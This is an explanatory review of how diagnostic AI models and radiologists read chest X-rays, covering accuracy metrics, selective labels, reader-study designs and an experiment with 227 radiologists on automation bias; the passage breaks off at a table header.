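# AI Models and Clinicians Reading Chest Images and Patient Records: What Each Adds, How Clinicians Use the Predictions, and How to Test the Combination

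## What the AI model reports and how readings are scored

Diagnostic AI models turn a medical image or a patient's record into a probability of disease, an alert or a draft report. In chest medicine, the image is usually an X-ray or a CT scan, and the record includes data such as vital signs and laboratory results. Most of these tools advise a clinician, who makes the decision. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual role of the tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions. The value of the advice depends on what the clinician already knows, so measuring it requires a way to score both the model and the clinician.

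### The image and the referring doctor's note

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets images for another doctor, who has seen the patient and wants to know, for example, whether pneumonia explains a fever. On a chest X-ray, air-filled lung looks dark and denser material looks pale. Radiologists call a pale area an opacity. They call it consolidation if fluid or other material has replaced the air in the lung's small air sacs. *Fleischner Society glossary of terms for thoracic imaging* (Bankier, 2024) makes explicit that "consolidation" describes the appearance without specifying its cause.

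The cause matters because the material may be watery fluid from a failing heart, pus from an infection, or blood. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity in a patient with a persistent cough, which is probably pus from pneumonia. Without the cough, cancer becomes more likely, since the opacity could then be blood. The case report *An Unusual Consolidation* describes a man whose X-ray suggested ordinary pneumonia in the left lower lung. He was bleeding into the lung because of drugs that prevent clotting, and an X-ray doesn't show which drugs a patient takes.

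Facts like these, which the clinician has and the AI model lacks, are called contextual information. Much of it reaches the radiologist through the referring doctor's note, which may be detailed, name one symptom, or give no clinical information. Georgiopoulos, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Adequate Clinical Information in Chest X‐Ray Requests*, asked radiologists at a Brisbane hospital what they wanted the note to include. Symptoms ranked first, followed by signs of infection, the question the doctor wanted answered, past heart and lung disease, and any history of cancer. Only six of the 38 radiologists invited took part, so the ranking reflects the views of a small part of one department.

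A good note usually improves the reading. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies, and most of the 16 on accuracy found a gain. The studies were of middling quality, and one of the larger ones on chest X-rays, with 247 images and five readers, found no difference. In a small 1981 experiment from the same review, readers found 84% of abnormalities when the history hinted at them, against 38% when the history was unrelated. They also made nine false-positive calls, all suggested by the history. To avoid being misled by the note, some radiologists look at the image first, according to an article on *chest radiograph interpretation* published by MDedge, a medical news site.

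More recent figures come from a study of children with suspected tuberculosis, *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis* (Hernanz-Lobo, Gómez-Valverde and colleagues, 2025). Experts read 75 X-rays without any history and then again with the child's age, symptoms and known contact with tuberculosis. The share of tuberculosis cases they recognised rose from 39% to 50%, and the share of other children they correctly cleared rose from 88% to 97%. Part of that gain probably comes from the researchers' choice of healthy controls without fever or respiratory symptoms, which meant the experts could classify some children from the symptoms alone.

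### From a probability to a call

An image classifier uses only the pixels. CheXpert, the model in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its developers trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients, adjusting the weights until the outputs fitted each X-ray's labels for fourteen common findings. For a new X-ray, it returns a probability for each finding, for example 0.72 for fluid around the lung and 0.15 for consolidation. One patient can have several findings, so the probabilities need not add up to one.

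A clinical prediction model does the same with numbers from the record. In its traditional form, logistic regression, it multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × heart rate + b₃ × white cell count + …

Newer models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible calculation, but they still output a probability. This can be the probability that the patient has a disease now or that they will develop one later, such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

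A probability does not say what to do. For that, someone has to choose a threshold above which the hospital treats the case as positive, and the choice follows from the cost of the two possible errors. Calling a case positive carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Calling it negative carries an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. The positive call is therefore the better one whenever

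p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/9 and the threshold is a probability of 10%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through this case for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between extensive and conservative surgery. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%. Two doctors can therefore agree on the probability but make different calls, and both can be reasoning correctly. If a study records only the calls, we can't tell whether doctors differ in what they know or in how cautious they are.

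### Scoring the calls

In a validation study of ADNEX, 434 of 894 women had a malignant tumour. At the 10% threshold, the model classed 578 women as high risk, of whom 414 had cancer. It missed 20 cancers and correctly classed 296 women as low risk. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative, here 296 of 460 benign tumours, or 64%.

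When a result is positive, the doctor needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. Neither figure gives this probability, which is called the positive predictive value and is 414 of 578 here, or 72%. It depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose an AI model for pneumonia has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% each, and three hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients.

| Patients with pneumonia, per 1,000 | Correctly called positive | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
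|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 20 | 80 | 69% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99 | 8% |

In the first hospital, where one patient in five has pneumonia, about two in three positive calls are right. In the third, only one in twelve is right. The model is the same in every row, but as pneumonia becomes rarer, there are fewer true cases and more healthy people who can trigger false alarms. The table slightly overstates the model's performance because it holds sensitivity fixed, while patients in low-risk groups often have milder disease that is harder to see.

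Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, does not show the problem because it is 90% in all three hospitals. In the third, a program that called every patient healthy would be 99% accurate but miss every sick patient. For this reason, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* warns against accuracy as a measure for rare conditions.

### Scoring the probabilities

Sensitivity and specificity both change with the threshold. Lowering it means the model catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. ADNEX reached an AUC of 0.91, on a scale where guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1.

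The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not whether its probabilities are right. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, though a woman almost certain to have cancer would then appear to have a risk below 1%. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the disease occurs, so about 20 in 100 patients given a probability of 20% should have it. ADNEX did less well on calibration. The validation study found 23% more cancers than the model's probabilities implied, so some women whose true risk was just above the 10% threshold may have been given a probability below it.

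The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for disease and 0 for none. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the patient has the disease and 0.81 if not, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Lower is better, and on average no set of probabilities scores better than the correct ones. A model's score needs to be compared with that of a model that gives every patient the average risk, and so doesn't distinguish between patients. Such a model scores 0.25 when half the patients are ill, 0.09 when a tenth are, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is, so a low score for a rare disease may mean very little.

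None of these measures accounts for the harm that errors cause, but net benefit does. It is the share of all patients who are true positives minus the share who are false positives, with the second share multiplied by the odds at the threshold. For ADNEX at 10%, this gives 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9), or 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would score 0.43 on the same counts. The model improves on that policy only slightly, despite its AUC of 0.91, because half the women have cancer and a miss counts as nine times worse than a false alarm.

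### Where the right answer comes from

Scoring a reading requires knowing whether the patient was ill. Researchers call the answer they score against the reference standard. It may be a CT scan, a blood test, a later diagnosis or the judgment of a panel of experts, but many findings on a chest X-ray have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an enlarged heart, which doctors can establish only by imaging, by opening the chest or at autopsy. They used a panel of five specialists instead, which is a common solution but has its own faults.

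Where a definitive test does exist, doctors order it mainly for patients they already suspect have the disease. The true answer is therefore recorded for only some patients, who differ from the rest. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. At the first hospital in the table, for example, every patient with a positive call might get a confirming CT scan, but only one in ten of the others. The scanned patients would then include all 180 true positives and all 80 false positives, but only 2 of the 20 missed cases and 72 of the 720 healthy patients with a negative call. A researcher who counted only scanned patients would report a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 47%, when the model's true figures are both 90%.

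When doctors test only selected patients, an AI model can rank those patients fairly well but rank the untested ones worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) adapted three AI models to predict from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which emergency patients would need a stent or bypass. Doctors use catheterisation, an invasive test, to establish the state of the coronary arteries definitively. In these data, 2,437 visits led to catheterisation, and 65,854 led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Among catheterised patients, the models had an AUC of 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers couldn't see the arteries of the untested patients, so they looked at major cardiac events over the next 30 days instead, and the AUC was 0.38 to 0.48. An AUC below 0.5 means that the models tended to give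 lower scores to the patients who went on to have an event. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the outcomes differ between the two groups.

Schubert and colleagues offer an explanation based on how doctors choose whom to test. Doctors send a patient with a normal electrocardiogram for catheterisation only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood test. Among tested patients, a normal recording therefore often accompanies disease, and a model trained on them learns this pattern, which does not hold among untested patients. Results from a second set of models fit this explanation. In untested patients, a model trained to detect blocked arteries, which usually show on the recording, kept an AUC of 0.71, while one trained to detect unstable angina, which often does not show, fell to 0.31. Schubert and colleagues expect a similar problem with mammograms, since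 some breast cancers are invisible on the image and are biopsied for other reasons. A chest X-ray model trained on CT-confirmed disease could fail in the same way if doctors had sent some patients with clear X-rays for a scan because they were coughing blood.

Treatment decisions can also leave the correct answer unknown. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, they can't learn whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as an especially high-stakes case of selective labels.

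### Three separate questions

Even a perfect reference standard would show only how accurate the AI model is. Before giving the model's output to clinicians, a hospital also needs to know whether it contains information they lack. Suppose a radiologist and an AI model each find 80 of 100 pneumonias. The model adds no detections if they find the same 80, but together they could find all 100 if they miss different patients. Each has a sensitivity of 80% in both cases, so the two cases can't be distinguished by sensitivity alone. Agarwal and colleagues start with the reverse question of what the radiologist knows that the model does not.

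The benefit of a model also depends on how well the clinician uses its output. In each case, the clinician has to decide whether to follow the model or overrule it, usually without learning which was right. A radiologist who dismisses correct warnings and accepts false ones will do worse with the model than without it, even if the model provides a lot of new information. Testing how well clinicians use the output requires observing their decisions with and without it.

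The last question is whether the patient benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, notes that a good prediction does not necessarily improve care unless it changes a decision, prevents an error, saves time or has some other practical use. For example, suspecting lung cancer earlier is of little use to a patient who then waits just as long for the CT scan. A model that detects nothing a radiologist would miss might still help by moving urgent X-rays to the front of the queue.

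## Reader studies: the AI model against radiologists and alongside them

In a reader study, clinicians interpret stored images, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard. The simplest version compares the AI model with the clinicians on the same images, which helps show whether the model could read the images in their place. To test whether the model helps clinicians, researchers have them read the images both with and without its output.

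### Early comparisons with a few radiologists

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) tested a neural network for detecting pneumonia against four Stanford radiologists with between 4 and 28 years of experience. The network and the radiologists labelled the same 420 X-rays and were scored by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which falls with every miss and every false alarm. The network scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best radiologist scored 0.442.

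Rajpurkar and colleagues took each set of labels in turn as the right answer, without a CT scan or expert panel to confirm it. They scored CheXNet against the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. A radiologist who alone recognised a real pneumonia therefore got a lower score. The scores measure agreement, and values around 0.4 suggest that the radiologists often disagreed about which X-rays showed pneumonia.

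To test whether the model's lead was due to chance, Rajpurkar and colleagues redrew the 420 images at random 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval for the lead ran from 0.005 to 0.084. This interval accounts for chance in the choice of images but not in the choice of radiologists. The four radiologists' scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.442, so a different four could easily have eliminated the lead.

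*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the model that Agarwal and colleagues later used. Eight radiologists labelled 500 X-ray examinations. The majority vote of five served as a separate reference standard for testing the model and the other three radiologists. For each of these three, Irvin and colleagues checked whether some threshold would give the model higher sensitivity than the radiologist at the same specificity.

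By that test, the model beat all three radiologists at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs. It beat two of the three on consolidation and none on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. It did not beat the radiologists' majority vote, even on the first three findings. Irvin and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Radiologists outperformed AI models in two larger comparisons. In *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI*, 204 radiologists from 11 countries read chest and breast images and reached an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for eight commercial AI models. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reported that radiologists were better than four commercial tools at identifying lung disease on chest X-rays. Both studies date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how current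 models would rank.

### How a multi-reader multi-case study works

The standard design is the multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers interpret many cases under at least two conditions, such as with and without the AI model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends this design in its *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images.

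Researchers usually enrich the set of X-rays with diseased cases, because a consecutive series may contain too few to measure sensitivity precisely. If 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), 500 consecutive X-rays contain about ten, and one extra detection would raise sensitivity by ten percentage points. Researchers may also add cases that are harder than usual. The FDA accepts both practices but advises against picking cases according to how well the AI model performs on them. It also warns that enrichment will probably change how readers perform. A reader who sees disease on every second X-ray may come to expect it and call doubtful cases positive, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

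Reader studies also need a reference standard, ideally one that doesn't depend on the readers or the model. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used tissue samples to confirm the cancers and two years of normal follow-up to confirm the other cases. Chest X-ray studies often rely on a panel instead. In a Google Health project that RSNA described, radiologists reached consensus on about 41% of labels after a first reading and on almost 97% after a panel review. The researchers could use the panel's labels, but radiologists can agree on a label that is wrong.

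The readers then interpret the cases in one of two ways. In sequential reading, a reader records an answer without the AI model, then immediately sees its output and records a second answer. The FDA gives this design as an example for tools intended as a second check. Because the two answers are recorded within minutes, forgetting or a bad day can't explain the difference between them. However, the aided answer always involves a second look at the case, and a reader who knows that help is coming may take less care over the first answer. In crossover reading, the reader goes through the cases in separate sessions, once without the model and once with its output available throughout. This is closer to how a radiologist would use a tool that runs during the reading.

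In a crossover study, radiologists read the same cases with and without the AI model, so they need a washout, an interval long enough to forget the cases. The FDA recommends at least four weeks. In *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model*, 32 radiologists waited at least four months between sessions, but all of them read without the AI model first, so any improvement from practice would be credited to the model. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a 2026 study with three radiologists, had no formal washout, so its readers were more likely to remember cases, but it reduced the bias from practice by making aided and unaided readings equally likely to come first.

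### Allowing for differences between readers and cases

A hospital that buys an AI model has different radiologists and patients from those in the study, so the analysis has to estimate how much the result would vary with another sample of each. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the usual method, which treats a reader's AUC in one condition as an overall average plus four parts: the effect of the condition, the reader's general skill, the reader's individual response to that condition, and an error from using a limited set of cases.

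The researchers want to know the average gain over J readers. General skill cancels out if the same people read in both conditions. The variance of the estimated gain is then

(2 / J) × [R + E − C₁ + (J − 1) × (C₂ − C₃)].

Here R is the variance of the readers' individual responses, and E is the variance of the errors. The errors are correlated because everyone reads the same cases. C₁ is the covariance between one reader's errors in the two conditions. C₂ is the covariance between two readers' errors in the same condition, and C₃ between two readers' errors in different conditions.

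Adding cases shrinks E and the covariances but not R, whose effect only more readers can reduce. A very large image set therefore can't make up for having too few readers. Hillis and Schartz show this with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two types of MRI scan. They calculated that, for an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05, a new study would need 134 cases with eight readers and 213 with five. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. An analysis that ignored differences between readers would need only 126 cases with five readers, but its result would apply only to those five people. Hillis and Schartz advise using at least four readers, and preferably more, to draw conclusions about readers in general.

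Reader studies can detect differences with few cases because they subtract out C₁. An unusually hard X-ray tends to lower a reader's score both with and without the AI model, so much of its effect cancels when the two scores are subtracted. In the MRI example, eight radiologists who read 134 cases both ways would have about the same chance of detecting the difference as 20 radiologists, ten for each type of scan, with 135 cases. This is a strong reason to use the design, because a study in live practice usually can't have many clinicians read the same patient's image twice, and the FDA notes that such a study may need an impractically large number of patients if the disease is rare.

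AUC may improve without decisions changing much. The FDA therefore recommends that researchers also report sensitivity and specificity from explicit decisions, such as whether to call a patient back. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, the AI model raised the AUC modestly and shortened reading times but did not significantly change diagnostic accuracy.

### Who gains from the AI model

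In *Effect of a comprehensive deep-learning model*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) used the crossover design with twenty radiologists, who read an enriched set of 2,568 chest X-ray cases with and without an AI model, three months apart. Averaged over 127 findings, their AUC rose from 0.713 without the model to 0.808 with it. The improvement was significant for 102 findings, and accuracy fell for none.

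The model alone scored 0.957, so the radiologists would have scored much higher by copying it. They may have overruled it when it was right. Part of the gap could also come from the measure, since a model's probabilities can rank every case, while a person who uses only a few levels of confidence leaves many cases tied. The average also gives rare findings the same weight as common ones.

More recent studies compare clinicians with different amounts of experience. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, studied emergency and intensive care patients at a Tokyo hospital. Such patients often have to lie on their backs for the X-ray, which makes trapped air harder to see. The reference standard was a CT scan within six hours of the X-ray. The researchers counted each side of the chest separately, giving 114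 sides with a pneumothorax and 340 without.

The AI model marks suspicious areas with a heatmap but doesn't name the abnormality. On its own, it had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 94%. It found 97% of the pneumothoraces more than 35 mm deep on CT, which are more likely to need a drain, but only 45% of the smaller ones.

Three intensive care specialists and three residents (doctors in training) read the X-rays sequentially. With the heatmap, the residents' sensitivity rose from 47% to 57%, while their specificity stayed at about 96%. The specialists' sensitivity hardly changed, from 66% to 68%, but their specificity rose from 91% to 96%, so they raised about half as many false alarms.

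Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the specialists' sensitivity was already too high to improve much. That fits the large pneumothoraces, 94% of which the specialists found without help, but not the small ones, which they often missed. The AI model also missed most of the small ones, which more likely explains why the specialists improved little on them. The comparison between residents and specialists is also uncertain because the doctors read different sets of X-rays, and only one to three of them read each X-ray.

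Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs*, tested readers with a wider range of experience at a hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan. The 18 readers included radiographers, who take the X-rays and are often the first to see them. All 18 rated the same 125 X-rays on a five-point scale, first without the AI model and a month later with it. Of these, 52 showed a pneumothorax and 41 showed skin folds, which can look like one. An experienced chest radiologist set the reference standard using earlier and later X-rays, CT scans and patient records.

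| Readers (three in each group) | AUC without the AI model | AUC with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 0.908 | 0.933 | 0.025 |
| Senior radiology residents | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiology residents | 0.777 | 0.864 | 0.087 |
| Residents in general postgraduate training | 0.711 | 0.832 | 0.121 |
| Senior radiographers | 0.840 | 0.879 | 0.039 |
| Junior radiographers | 0.607 | 0.837 | 0.230 |

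The junior radiographers, who had less than a year of experience, gained most. With the AI model, they did about as well as senior radiographers did without it. This could matter at night, when a junior staff member may be the only person to see an X-ray for some time. Their improvement does not show that they could tell when the model was right, because the model alone had an AUC of 0.965, and a reader who started near 0.6 could gain a lot just by following it more often than not.

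The size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table. Every reader worked without the model first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Ho and colleagues compared the AUCs with DeLong's test, which accounts for variation between cases but not between readers. Each group had only three people, so the results are weak evidence about junior radiographers elsewhere.

### When the reference standard favours the AI model

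In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, Giuliani, Masci and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists in Rome, each with less than a year of experience, read 500 X-rays, then read them again three months later with an AI model. A senior radiologist set the reference standard, also with that model's help.

Suppose a set of X-rays contains 100 real nodules and a junior radiologist finds 80. The AI model marks ten harmless shadows as nodules, and the senior radiologist accepts them, so the reference standard contains 110 nodules. Without the model, the junior's sensitivity is 80 out of 110, or 73%. With the model, the junior accepts the same ten shadows and scores 90 out of 110, or 82%. The junior's sensitivity has risen by nine points, even though the junior found no additional real nodules and made ten new mistakes, none of which counts as a false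 alarm.

In the Rome study, the two juniors' sensitivity rose from 80.6% and 82.9% to 99.7% and 99.0%. Without an independent standard, we can't tell how much of this rise comes from the shared model. The senior radiologist also recorded 600 findings, while the juniors recorded only 449 and 502 with the model's help. They can't have found 99% of the 600, so the percentages are probably of patients rather than findings. Specificity fell from 93% and 96% to 88% and 90%, even though the standard probably hid some false alarms. Giuliani and colleagues found that the juniors had accepted some of the model's false positives without critical review.

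Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, scored the same answers against two different standards. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without an AI model, in two sessions held 28 days apart in randomised order. The model was trained on the labels in a public image repository. Scored against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the model to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002).

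A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing those labels. After discussion, they classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The gain was also not significant when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones either all as healthy or all as diseased. Most of the original gain had come from those 23 images, on which the AI model's predictions had shifted students' answers towards the repository's label.

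The panel's answers may be no better than the repository's. Before their discussion, the three panel members agreed on the exact grade only slightly more often than chance would produce (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the secondary tests also found a small gain measured against the panel's answers. Still, the experiment shows that the apparent benefit of an AI model can depend on which experts supply the answers.

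Chest X-ray models can have the same problem. CheXpert's training labels came from radiologists' reports at Stanford Hospital, so testing a model against more of those reports would reward it for repeating that hospital's habits. Irvin and colleagues avoided this by having radiologists label the test images from scratch.

### What stored cases leave out

An enriched set makes it hard to judge what a gain is worth in ordinary work. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 sides of the chest have a pneumothorax, and that the Tokyo doctors read with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the study. With the AI model, the specialists would find 14 pneumothoraces instead of 13 and raise about 43 false alarms instead of 89, which would spare many patients an unnecessary CT scan. The residents would find 11 instead of 9, but raise 37 false alarms instead of 32. The doctors might well read differently,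 though, if they saw a pneumothorax so rarely.

Readers in a study also work under easier conditions. Giuliani and colleagues set no time limit and acknowledge that this may overstate performance in a busy department. A wrong answer on a stored case harms nobody, so readers may be more or less cautious than they would be with a patient. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether the better readings would have changed patients' treatment.

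One or two sessions are too short to show how habits develop. Over several months, a radiologist may learn which alerts to ignore, or may stop looking carefully at areas the AI model leaves unmarked. In *Assessment of the effect of a comprehensive chest radiograph deep learning model* (2021), Seah and several co-authors went on to study radiologists who used an AI model in their daily reporting.

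In both pneumothorax studies, and in the CheXNet and CheXpert comparisons, the readers were also given only the images. Withholding the referring doctor's note makes unaided radiologists perform worse than they do in practice, and so may exaggerate how much the AI model adds. A later experiment with 227 radiologists varied both the patient history and the AI output. Only a trial on patients can show whether better readings lead to better care.

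## An experiment with 227 radiologists: AI predictions and patient history

Most reader studies compare readings with and without an AI model's output. Agarwal and colleagues also varied whether the radiologist saw the patient's history, which the AI model never had. They could then compare how much the predictions and the history each helped, and examine how radiologists combined the predictions with their own judgment. They released the paper in 2023 and a revised version in August 2026.

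### Cases, conditions and answers

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system, none of whose X-rays had been used to train the AI model. A radiologist saw an X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with the patient's history, with the AI model's predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The predictions were CheXpert's probabilities for its list of common findings.

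Radiologists used a slider to give their own probability for each finding. If they thought a finding was possible, they also said whether they would treat it or follow it up. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, describe the full list of 104 findings, which ranges from broad categories to specific diagnoses.

With both answers, researchers can separate what radiologists believe from how cautious they are. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the probability at which each radiologist would act on a finding. The median threshold was about 33%, which implies that a radiologist at the median treats a miss as about twice as bad as a false alarm. The middle half of the estimates ran from about 21% to 56%. Because caution varied so much, the main results concern the probabilities.

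Before starting, radiologists read about the AI model's accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its predictions and had to pass a short test. One question checked that they knew the model used only the image. About 60% had worked with AI tools before.

### Three ways of assigning cases

As in other reader studies, every radiologist worked both with and without the AI model. Agarwal and colleagues assigned the cases in three ways.

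| | Radiologists | Cases per radiologist | How often each radiologist read a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | Once, with 15 cases in each of the four conditions |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60 | Four times, once in each condition, at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50 | Twice, first without the AI model and then with it |

In Design 1, radiologists could not remember a case from an earlier reading, but the design also could not show how a prediction changed a radiologist's mind about a particular patient. Design 2 shows this directly if radiologists forgot the earlier predictions, which they seem to have done. In the second session, their answers were closer to the AI model's when they could see its prediction at the time, but not when they had seen it only in the first session. Design 3 does not rely on radiologists forgetting predictions but, like any sequential reading,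 involves a second look at the X-ray.

The radiologists in Designs 1 and 3 worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and those in Design 2 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. When they had the patient history but no AI predictions, their readings agreed with the reference standard about as often as the original Stanford reports did, so there is little sign that they were less skilled or careful than radiologists in ordinary practice.

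The reference standard came from five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years of experience. They read every case with the history and without the AI model. Agarwal and colleagues averaged the five specialists' probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 50%. They measured each participant's deviation as the distance of their probability from 1 if the finding was present, or from 0 if it was absent. For example, a radiologist who gave a probability of 30% to an absent finding had a deviation of 0.3.

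The main analysis covers two broad findings that the researchers chose in advance. One is airspace opacity, a pale area in the lung. The other is cardiomediastinal abnormality, an abnormal outline of the heart or of the tissues between the lungs.

### A better AI model, but no better readings

On these two findings, the AI model had an AUC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. It did better than 89% of them on atelectasis but only 43% on pneumothorax. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how well a radiologist could do by combining their own judgment with the model's predictions in the best way. They fitted a logistic regression to the model's predictions and the probabilities radiologists gave when they had the patient history but not the predictions. The combination had an AUC of 0.88, higher than the AI model alone and higher than 86% of the radiologists.

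When radiologists could see the AI model's predictions, their probabilities were 18.3% closer to the model's but no closer to the reference standard. Their average deviation from that standard was 0.226 with neither the patient history nor the predictions, and the predictions changed it by +0.003, with a standard error of 0.004. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.005 to +0.011, so an average improvement of more than about 2% is unlikely. Radiologists also took about six seconds longer per case with the predictions.

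The size of the experiment is unlikely to explain why it found no gain. In a pilot with five radiologists, the AI model had raised accuracy on airspace opacity by 1.5 percentage points. The researchers calculated from this pilot that they would need at least 4,000 readings, and they collected more (Rajpurkar, 2024, *Reporting Summary*).

The history did help, lowering the average deviation by 0.009, or 4.0%. Radiologists spent about eight more seconds per case when they had it. Its effect was about the same with and without the AI model, so the predictions didn't replace what radiologists learned from the history.

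The AI model's average effect was nearly zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. When the model gave a finding a probability below 20%, radiologists who saw the prediction came closer to the reference standard. When it gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they moved further away. Suppose that three patients have no opacity. For two of them, the model predicts 5%, and the radiologist lowers their estimate from 20% to 15%. For the third, the model predicts 40%, and the radiologist raises their estimate from 10% to 20%. The two improvements total 10 percentage points and the third estimate worsens by 10, so the average deviation stays the same even though the radiologist changed all three answers.

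Similarly, the AI predictions helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own and hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

This harm is hard to explain if radiologists use the predictions correctly. Someone who knows how reliable a prediction is can give it the right weight, including none, so they shouldn't do worse on average for having seen it. Economists and statisticians call such a person a Bayesian, after Bayes' rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

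Some of the harm may come from the way Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers. Unlike the Brier score, the absolute deviation does not reward honest probabilities. If 30% of patients have an opacity, a radiologist who gives each patient a 30% probability has an average deviation of 0.42, while one who gives each patient 0% has an average deviation of 0.30. A radiologist who was too sure of a negative reading and became more realistic after seeing an uncertain prediction could therefore score worse. The scoring can't explain all of the harm, though, because the uncertain predictions also led to more wrong decisions about treatment and follow-up.

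### What a correct update looks like

To find out what radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation for how they changed their minds. Let q be the radiologist's probability before seeing the prediction and p the probability afterwards. The equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b × log(LR) + d × log(q / (1 − q)).

LR, the likelihood ratio of the AI model's prediction, is how many times more common that prediction is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and one below 1 is evidence against it. The weight b shows how much the radiologist relies on the prediction, and d shows how much they rely on their own judgment. Both weights are 1 for a Bayesian.

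Automation neglect means that b is smaller than d, so the radiologist gives the prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment. Automation bias is the reverse.

A radiologist can also use the wrong likelihood ratio. The AI prediction and the radiologist's judgment are based on the same image, so a shadow that raises the prediction will often make the radiologist more suspicious too. The correct ratio is therefore calculated from patients whose X-rays look equally suspicious to the radiologist. A radiologist who uses the ratio for all patients counts the same shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this error signal dependence neglect.

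Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have an opacity. The AI model gives 100 patients a 40% probability of having one, and 40 of them do while 60 do not. These 100 patients include 20% of all patients with an opacity (40 of 200) and 7.5% of all those without (60 of 800), so the likelihood ratio is 20 / 7.5, or 2.67. If we know nothing else about a patient, a prediction of 40% is evidence for an opacity because it is twice the base rate of 20%.

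In a different group of 100 patients, the radiologist has given each a probability of 60%. The radiologist is well calibrated, so 60 of them have an opacity. The AI model has given 40% to 28 of the 100 patients, consisting of 12 of the 60 with an opacity (20%) and 16 of the 40 without (40%). A prediction of 40% is therefore half as common among patients with an opacity as among those without, a ratio of 0.5. For an X-ray that already looks suspicious to the radiologist, 40% is a low score and should be reassuring. The correct probability for these 28 patients is 12 out of 28, or 43%.

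| How the radiologist uses the prediction | LR | b | d | Probability, starting from 60% |
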